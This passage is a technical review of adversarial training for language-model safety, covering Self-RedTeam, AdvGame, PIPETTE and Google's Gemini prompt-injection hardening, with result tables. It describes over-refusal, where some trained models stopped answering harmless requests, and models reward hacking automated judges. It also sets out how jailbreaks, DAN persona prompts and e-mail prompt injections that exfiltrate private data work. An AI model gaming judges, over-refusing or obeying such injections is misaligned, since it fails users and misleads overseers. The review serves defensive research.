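Liu and colleagues trained five open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of which was "abliterated", with its safety behaviour removed. The table gives percentages before and after training. The two attack columns show the share of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak and HarmBench test sets that drew a harmful answer. Compliance is the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests, written to look like attacks, that the model answered.

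| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

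Attack success fell on every model, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on the best Qwen model. The paper's headline improvement of up to 95% is much larger than most of these reductions. It matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests from another test set, where the success rate fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%.

Three further tests used attacks that adapt to the model's replies or search for a successful wording. One was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a request in response to the replies. It succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 30.5% of the time before training and 18.5% after. Another was X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns and remained much more effective. Its success rate fell only from 88% to 80% on the same model and from 76% to 66% on the largest one. Each Self-RedTeam round consists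 of one request and one answer, so the defender is never trained against attacks that build up gradually.

To test whether the attacker's learning helped, Liu and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as a defender only, on a fixed set of requests. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against this defender and 37.2% of the time against the defender trained through self-play. On DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without restrictions, the success rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6% respectively. The self-play attacker also wrote more varied attacks than an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

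Both of these defenders also had some ordinary training on conversations that the original model had written. Self-play without these conversations produced a safer model, with 27.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeding, but made its answers to ordinary requests worse. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, its win rate dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversations restored the win rate to 38.1% but raised the attack success rate by ten percentage points.

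### Refusing too much

Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations. That method almost eliminated Llama's harmful answers. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, the share that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Self-play has the same tendency when the model does not reason in private first. In that version, Llama complied with only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests and abliterated Llama with 47.0%, compared with 93.6% and 80.6% under the full method. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the private reasoning, but the full method also included the ordinary conversations. They report each combination for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where private reasoning alone raised compliance only from 94.8% to 95.5%, and adding the conversations raised it to 96.9%.

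La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that the theorem itself cannot rule out such behaviour, because a defender that refuses every request also satisfies it. Suppose that a defender is unsure how to answer the attacker's requests. If it answers, it gives a safe and helpful reply worth 0.5 with probability 0.6, and an unsafe one worth −1 with probability 0.4. The expected score is

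$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.1$$

Refusal scores zero, so this defender does better by refusing. With these scores, answering beats refusing on average only if the reply is safe more than two thirds of the time.

This example alone does not establish an equilibrium, because a more capable defender might always find the safe reply and earn 0.5. An equilibrium requires the attacker to send only requests on which no defender can expect to score above zero. Always refusing is then a best response, and the attacker cannot lower a refusing defender's score any further. La Malfa and colleagues assume such an attacker but do not show that training produces one.

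They also describe an equilibrium at the other extreme, where the defender refuses malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. The attacker again sends only malicious requests, since any other request would let the defender score above zero. Both the ideal defender and the useless one therefore refuse every request they receive and score zero. The game can't distinguish them because they would differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker never sends.

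This objection is serious for the theorem as a description of a good chat model, but weaker for Self-RedTeam's training. The seeds include harmless requests, half of them reach the defender without rewriting, and the defender scores 2 points less for refusing one than for answering it. Qwen's compliance figures show that training did not make it refuse everything. Llama's low compliance figures without private reasoning show that these precautions are not always enough.

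### One set of parameters for two opponents

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one model for both roles. Let $\theta$ be its parameters, $J_D$ the defender's expected reward and $J_A$ the attacker's. The combined update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J_D + \nabla_\theta J_A = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\right)\right]$$

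When the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more probable and the attack less probable. When an attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the unsafe answer less probable and the attack more probable. An attacker with its own parameters would also drop failed attacks and repeat successful ones, but here the attacker and defender share parameters, so training the model to resist a kind of request can also make it worse at writing such requests.

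A small update to the defender, with step size $\eta$, shows how strong this effect is:

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J_D) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta \, \nabla_\theta J_A \cdot \nabla_\theta J_D$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the attacker gets weaker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then settles into agreement with itself, and the attacker no longer puts much pressure on the defender. Their analysis leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role to play. Those instructions might let the model keep the roles largely separate, so only experiments can show how much the roles interfere with each other.

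The team froze the original model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's behaviour. The adapters were between 0.9% and 3.3% of the model's size. In a test on 100 harmful requests against the same untrained Qwen models, the separate attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Because both were tested against the same models, this is good evidence that separating the roles makes the attacker stronger, although with only 100 requests, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

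The effect on the defender is less clear. In the table, lower percentages are better.

| Qwen model | Defender | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Self-RedTeam | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 |
| 3 billion | Separate adapters | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| 7 billion | Self-RedTeam | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| 7 billion | Separate adapters | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
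| 14 billion | Self-RedTeam | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| 14 billion | Separate adapters | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model a great deal but made little difference at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, they were worse on two of the three tests. Self-RedTeam had the advantage of updating every parameter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. It does show that a stronger attacker need not produce a stronger defender. Adapter training was sometimes unstable, and in one typical failure the model produced only exclamation marks.

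### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues avoid the conflict by training two complete models. They reason that a model able to write harmful attacks when instructed is unsafe to use as the defender. Their method, AdvGame, also changes the rewards, the judge and how the models generate training examples.

In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the defender is good for the attacker. If the attacker can make the defender produce gibberish, it wins, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy and teaches the defender little. In AdvGame each player has its own goal:

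| Seed | Defender earns a reward for | Attacker earns a reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A helpful answer | Making the defender deflect |
| Harmful | A good deflection | Getting a helpful answer |

For each kind of seed, the attacker wants the response that the defender is meant to give to the other kind. To succeed, it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and neither player is rewarded for gibberish. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players can do badly at once.

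A deflection engages with the request and offers safe information on a related subject, such as the general science behind a dangerous device. Under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and an excellent deflection scores 8 to 10. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, rewards a refusal more than any other harmless reply to a harmful request.

For each seed, the attacker writes two requests, and the judge, a larger language model, discards any that have lost the seed's meaning. The defender answers each remaining request twice. The judge sees both answers together and picks the better one. It then compares the attacker's two requests using the defender's better answer to each, so the attacker has to beat that better answer. If only one request keeps the seed's meaning, that request wins automatically.

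Paulus and colleagues use pairs because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving a single answer an accurate score. The defender then learns from each pair by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $q(y)$ is the probability that the defender now gives answer $y$, divided by the probability that its original version gave it. The loss falls as the defender becomes more likely than its original version to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how closely the defender stays to its original behaviour. The attacker minimises the same kind of loss over its pair of requests.

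AdvGame keeps a second copy of each model, whose parameters are a running average over recent steps. These copies, rather than the newest versions of the models, write the requests and answers used for training. The copies change more smoothly than the models themselves, so neither model has to adapt to every brief change in the other.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but only for players that can freely set the probability of every possible text. The defender at this equilibrium also knows the original seed, which a real defender has to infer from the attacker's wording. Paulus and colleagues do not claim that every answer at the equilibrium is safe.

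### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared these with Self-RedTeam's published Qwen model and a Llama version they trained using Self-RedTeam's public code. All figures are percentages. ArenaHard measures the quality of ordinary answers. Higher scores are better for both ArenaHard and compliance.

| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak compliance | XSTest compliance | ArenaHard |
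|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 41.0 |

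On Qwen, AdvGame greatly reduced attack success on all three tests, but compliance with harmless requests that look like attacks fell by 5.6 points. The results for Llama are mixed. AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 6.4%, but the model also stopped answering nearly a third of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The success rate of DAN attacks fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and Self-RedTeam was more effective against them.

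Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing harmless requests in the style of an attack, so the defender got little practice answering them. Self-RedTeam's similar drop on Llama fits this explanation, but Paulus and colleagues did not test it by giving Llama a stronger attacker. XSTest compliance rose at the same time, perhaps because its questions contain alarming words but lack the structure of a jailbreak. They say adding harmless requests with that structure to the training data is a known remedy, but they left it out to study the attacker-defender game on its own.

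Other defences worked much better against DAN. Latent adversarial training, the lifelong method with alternating rounds, and a method that redirects harmful internal states all kept DAN's success rate at 1% or below, though they started from the slightly older Llama 3. Each had drawbacks. The lifelong method, for example, answered only 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard, compared with 69.9% and 41.0 for AdvGame. Its low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

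Results were similar for adaptive attacks written in readable text. On HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen model 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam and 45.0% for the original model. On Llama, the rates were 9.1%, 23.7% and 42.5%, respectively. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings of characters that are often unreadable, succeeded about a quarter of the time against both defences on both models. AdvGame has this limitation because it trains only on attacks in natural language.

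A developer could also use the trained attacker by itself to test other models, though anyone who obtained it could misuse it. AdvGame's Qwen attacker had ten attempts at each HarmBench request. It got at least one harmful answer for 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues removed one part at a time from the Qwen version to find out which parts produced the gains. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

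| Version | IFBench | ArenaHard | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not improve | 29.9 | 61.8 | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers singly | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaged weights | 27.3 | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The attacker in the second row learns to produce requests in the right format but gets no reward for fooling the defender. It still rewrites the seeds, so this is a direct test of how much an improving attacker adds. Removing that reward had a modest effect. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded about twice as often, while HarmBench results hardly changed. Judging in pairs and averaging the weights both mattered much more. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from a more reliable training signal and steadier updates.

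The value of averaging depends on the training method. Paulus and colleagues also built a version with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses numerical scores instead of pairs. Averaging made this version's defence worse, raising HarmBench attack success on Qwen from 14.9% to 33.6%. On Llama, the GRPO version without averaging had attack success rates of only 1.5% for WildJailbreak and 0.3% for DAN. But it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, and its ArenaHard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7.

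La Malfa and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026. MAGIC trains a separate attacker and defender and updates all the parameters of both, as AdvGame does, to stop the two roles from interfering with each other. TriPlay-RL adds an evaluator as a third player, which is meant to stabilise training. A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the attacker moves towards requests unlike those the evaluator was built for, so there is a good case for training it too, although its mistakes can then spread to the other two players.

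### Small models and automated judges

The defenders in these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies attacker training to deployed models, but it mainly targets prompt injection. Greater size might help either side, since a larger defender may find it easier to tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, but a larger attacker can write better disguises. Even within the narrow range tested, results did not always carry over between sizes, as separate adapters helped at 3 billion parameters but not at 14 billion.

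The models are small partly because this training takes a lot of computing power. A Self-RedTeam run took about two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors, and AdvGame allowed up to 48 hours on sixteen. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, because the attacker has to generate its requests during training.

Automated judges supply the rewards and also score most of the tests, so some of the measured gains could be reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, its results improved further on eight of eleven measures, including several that WildGuard scored. Their adaptive attacks also used judges that were not used in training. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come only from exploiting WildGuard's errors, but all of the judges are models and may make the same mistakes.

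Paulus and colleagues found signs of the problem in their experiments. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the rewards on held-out requests looked better, but the finished model was less safe and less useful. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the rewards, and they suggest this may be because the models were exploiting the smaller judge's mistakes.

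The choice of judge and test settings can also change the results a lot. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues report a 48.9% success rate for WildJailbreak attacks, La Malfa and colleagues report 72.6%, and Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, report 41.1%. This spread of more than 30 points is larger than many of the differences between methods. In all three papers, self-play made this model safer than the original, but figures from different papers cannot fairly be compared.

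## Why more attacks can produce a weaker defence

A defender learns only from the attacks it encounters in training. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever already works, so a developer may collect thousands of attacks that are mostly the same trick in different words. Training on them can fix one weakness while leaving others unfixed.

### How an attacker narrows

This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it also affects GANs. Suppose a GAN is learning to draw digits, and the discriminator currently scores the generator's sevens at 0.6 and its other digits at 0.5. The generator gets the highest average score by drawing only sevens, because the discriminator scores each picture separately and doesn't reward variety. The discriminator then learns to give the overproduced sevens lower scores, so the generator may switch to threes. This cycle can continue without the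 generator ever learning to draw all ten digits.

A GAN at least has a target that requires variety, since training can settle only when the generated digits match the real ones. An attacker rewarded for success has no such target. Most of the attackers in this section learn through GRPO, in which the attacker writes a group of attacks with the same goal, and the program compares each attack's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

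$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more probable. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed and earn a reward of 1. Three use a familiar trick and one uses a new one. Each success gets the same $A_i$, 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, so the familiar trick gets three times as much reinforcement as the new one.

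*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) followed this process update by update. In all 72 updates from three earlier training runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In a later run, the share of attacks that began with the most common four-word opening rose from 7–16% to 83–88%. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker came to use a single disguise, presenting almost every harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

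### PISmith and RL-Hammer

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker gives a defender better training data. It ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 training tasks. In each task, an agent had a job to do for its user, and the attacker wrote prompt injections to make the agent do something else. Against Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith yielded 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

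The team then trained copies of the agent on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Imitation taught it to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no injection. The test used 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attacks that were not part of the training. One attack used fixed injections, and the other two revised theirs over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack worked on.

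| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but only one of those gaps is wider than two tasks. If the two agents in that comparison were equally robust, a gap of eight tasks or more would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The Llama results are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith found only slightly more attacks there than RL-Hammer did (1,783 versus 1,671).

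The test was also deliberately hard. The team picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in general. The study gives good reason to doubt that a more successful attacker always supplies better training data, but it does not show that the data is usually worse.

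### Why measures of wording miss the repetition

The designers of both attackers had tried to encourage variety. PISmith's attacker gets a bonus for unpredictable word choice, but the bonus shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, which is when the attacker starts to benefit from repetition. RL-Hammer's designers tried rewarding attacks that shared few n-grams (short sequences of words) or whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were far apart. According to He and colleagues, the designers reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick.

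Two prompt injections can use the same trick and share hardly any n-grams. For example, one in an invoice and another in a hotel review might both claim that the user's task is already finished. Embeddings of the full text can also make these injections look far apart, because the names, addresses and account numbers differ.

Tava's measurements show that the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal fell by about half in one run, from 0.211 to 0.109, while a measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. Embeddings can therefore reveal some narrowing that n-grams miss, but an attacker can also raise its embedding score without finding a new strategy. When Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus for unpredictable wording, n-gram overlap fell from 0.42 to 0.30 and embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34. The attacks now mentioned documentaries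 and training courses as well as novels, but still placed each request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. The bonus also cut the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a larger one made the text incoherent.

### PIPETTE's reward for new strategies

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, compares explanations of attacks instead of their wording. For each successful injection, a small language model writes one or more short explanations of how the text diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The program turns each explanation into a vector and learns a dictionary of 32 basic strategies by minimising

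$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X - D\Gamma\|^2 + \alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

The columns of $X$ are the explanations and the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies. $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term is small when combinations of strategies reproduce the explanations well. The second term penalises large combinations, so each explanation combines only a few strategies.

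When the attacker writes a new injection, the program finds the dictionary strategies that best match its explanation. A language model then rates how fully they account for the attack, which gives a coverage score between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a coverage of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a coverage of 0.2 earns 0.8. Rewording an old trick should leave its coverage high, and strange text that fails earns nothing.

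The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, keeping the old explanations and adding new ones that it covered poorly. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If it held only recent attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies once they had dropped out.

He and colleagues also used the coverage score to check whether the earlier attackers had narrowed to fewer strategies. They built dictionaries from growing portions of each collection and measured how well these explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 steps. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the earlier collections were repetitive, but the team has not checked the language model's ratings against human ones. A score may also be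 low because thousands of copies of a common strategy can crowd a rare one out of a 32-entry dictionary, even though the rare one is still in the training data.

### Training the agent token by token

An agent cannot deal with a prompt injection just by refusing, because the user's task is harmless and the information the agent needs may be in the same document as the injection. Ordinary adversarial training made Llama-8B worse at completing users' tasks. With no attack present, it completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's tasks before this training, 29.9% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 15.5% after imitation learning. One likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning gives each attempt a single score, which is zero both when the agent obeys the injection and when it ignores the injection but abandons the user's task.

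PIPETTE trains the agent to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest material contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes after meeting an injection:

$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{p(y_j \mid \text{instruction to ignore the injection})}{p(y_j \mid \text{instruction to obey the injection})}$$

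The program can calculate this during training because the developer knows which text is the injection. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6 after the instruction to ignore the injection and 0.1 after the instruction to obey it. Its score is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, so training makes it more probable. If the probabilities were reversed, the score would be about −1.8. The agent's prompt contains neither instruction when it writes the token, so it has to learn to behave well without one.

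### PIPETTE's results and limits

PIPETTE's attacker found 8,299 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. He and colleagues used this collection with the same two ordinary training methods as before. The most successful attack then broke 8 of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning and 1 after imitation. On Llama-8B, it broke 4 after reinforcement learning and 2 after imitation. All four results are better than those for either rival's collection, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But the collections differed in size as well as variety, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

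Five kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded on average 33.3% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 13.5% against Llama-8B when the models had no defence. With PIPETTE's own training of the agent added, these rates were 0.48% and 0.43%. The next table gives success rates on the 40 hard tasks for the stronger of the two adaptive attacks. The earlier defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen, which both also train the model to resist injections.

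| Model | Original | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

These are large improvements, but the attacks adapted only by trial and error. They used a small attacking model and standard instructions that did not target PIPETTE's two checks. Attacks designed to get past those checks, or given many more attempts, might succeed more often.

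Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of clean tasks after training, up from 61.9%, and Llama-8B improved by one percentage point. The two larger models each lost about one point. The test had 97 tasks, so each change amounts to one to three tasks. During adaptive attacks, however, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task 87.5% to 90% of the time, down from 97.5%.

PIPETTE collects its attacks once, against the original agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after training. He et al. leave repeated rounds to future work. They suspect that an attacker starting from the original model would succeed too rarely against the trained agent to learn much.

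### Training against a moving defender

A defender that keeps changing might also make the attacker vary its methods, since old attacks stop working once the defender learns to resist them. Liu and colleagues tested this with Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns both roles at once. Its attacks were 21.8% more diverse, as measured by sentence embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed target fell into a few patterns, such as turning unrelated requests into disinformation campaigns. By the end, only about half of its rewritten requests were still harmful or harmless to match the original. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so a changing defender was not enough by itself. The diversity figure may also partly reflect rewording, because it comes from embeddings of the full text.

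Tava's results suggest that changing the defender may only delay the attacker's loss of diversity. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a changing defender kept 89% of its original diversity, compared with 50% for one facing a fixed defender. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. The length of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each condition only once, and the two runs already differed before the defender first changed. The eventual loss is better established, since three other runs with a changing defender, described in Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), ended with 61% to 63% of their original diversity.

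Differences in method might explain the disagreement. Tava rewarded the attacker only for success and gave the defender a short update after every second attacker update. Self-RedTeam updates both roles at every step and also rewards the attacker for preserving the purpose of the original request. Developers can instead train one attacker against many defenders at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

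Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against a changing attacker, and they suspect that the narrow range of attacks used in training weakened it. HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time, but DAN's persona prompts, which were unlike its training attacks, succeeded 24.0% of the time. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a stronger 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the resulting defender fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. That defender also answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, 88.8% compared with 95.6%.

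### Novelty rewards and broader searches

The most direct remedy is to reward attacks that differ from earlier ones. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had the attacker write a series of injections and rewarded it for making each one different, which increased their variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for similarity slightly lowered the attacker's success on familiar kinds of goal but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With other settings, the same penalty made training collapse. These results don't show whether training a model on more varied attacks strengthens its defence.

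Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, did test the defender. They found that attackers trained with novelty rewards still tended to produce either repetitive attacks or varied ones that failed. They instead used a GFlowNet, which learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two attacks were possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a GFlowNet would ideally produce them 60% and 40% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the first almost exclusively. They then retrained the original attacker on all the good attacks found, giving each equal weight.

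Chat models trained to refuse these attacks resisted other reinforcement-learning attackers better than models trained on those attackers' own output. This is direct evidence that variety can help a defence, although those attackers tend to repeat themselves and so are not the hardest to resist. However, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are prone to unstable training and mode collapse, especially when rewards are noisy, and proposes a version that learns from comparisons between pairs of attacks.

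Quality-diversity search keeps a grid of different kinds of attack and looks for a better example in each cell, so a strong attack of one kind cannot displace attacks of other kinds. The stronger adaptive attack in He and colleagues' tests works this way. On all three undefended models in the last table, it succeeded about twice as often as the other adaptive attack, which discards low-scoring attempts early. But it can need hundreds of agent runs for a single task, so He and colleagues used it to test defences and considered it impractical for generating thousands of training attacks.

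## Adversarial training of deployed agents against prompt injection

Most of the trained attackers described so far targeted small open models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used automated attackers to harden models that the public uses, mainly against prompt injection. As in the PIPETTE study, the agent has to ignore the injection and still finish the task. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's e-mail when one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private e-mails to a stranger. If the agent stops at the first suspicious line, it protects the private e-mails, but the user gets no summary and anyone who can send the user an e-mail can halt the agent.

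Training a model to avoid harmful content doesn't solve prompt injection, because the hidden instruction may be harmless in itself. An agent should forward a letter, for example, when the user asks it to. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, note that even a perfectly safe model could obey an injected instruction because it looks legitimate to the model. The agent therefore has to identify who gave the instruction. Developers train models to do this with an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's and text from a tool ranks lowest. However, current models do not separate instructions from data perfectly, and greater capability does not fix this. Google DeepMind has tested successive Gemini models since early 2024 and found that those better at following instructions were sometimes easier to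 attack.

### Hardening Gemini

Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against injections. In their main tests, an attacker plants text in an e-mail or a calendar event, and wins if the agent sends out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker knows neither the detail nor the conversation, so a single planted text has to work on many different users:

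$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{d,u}\left[A\big(M(u, d, x),\, d\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the planted text, $u$ the user's side of the conversation, $d$ the private detail and $M$ the model. $A$ is 1 if the model's output sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this average over real users, so the attack algorithms search for a text that works on invented conversations, and the team then tests it on others. In every setting, at least one of three algorithms succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

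To make training data, the team generated varied conversations involving many tools, then used the algorithms to produce thousands of planted texts that fooled the model. To get an example of the right response to each one, the team ran the model again with a warning placed after the planted text, and kept only the responses that ignored the injection and finished the user's task. Gemini 2.5 then learned to respond this way without the warning. The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether resistance carries over to a new tool.

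The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which the best planted text obtained a passport number. TAP and Actor Critic produce readable text, while Beam Search looks for strings of arbitrary tokens.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| E-mail | Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| E-mail | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
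| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but much of that drop came from Beam Search, and TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test. The two models differ in more than adversarial training, so the table does not isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues think the success rate of readable attacks fell less partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable.

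All of these attacks adapted to the model under test. Shi and colleagues had first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. They say that stopping there would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

They also report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard, but that comparison would not reveal a small loss.

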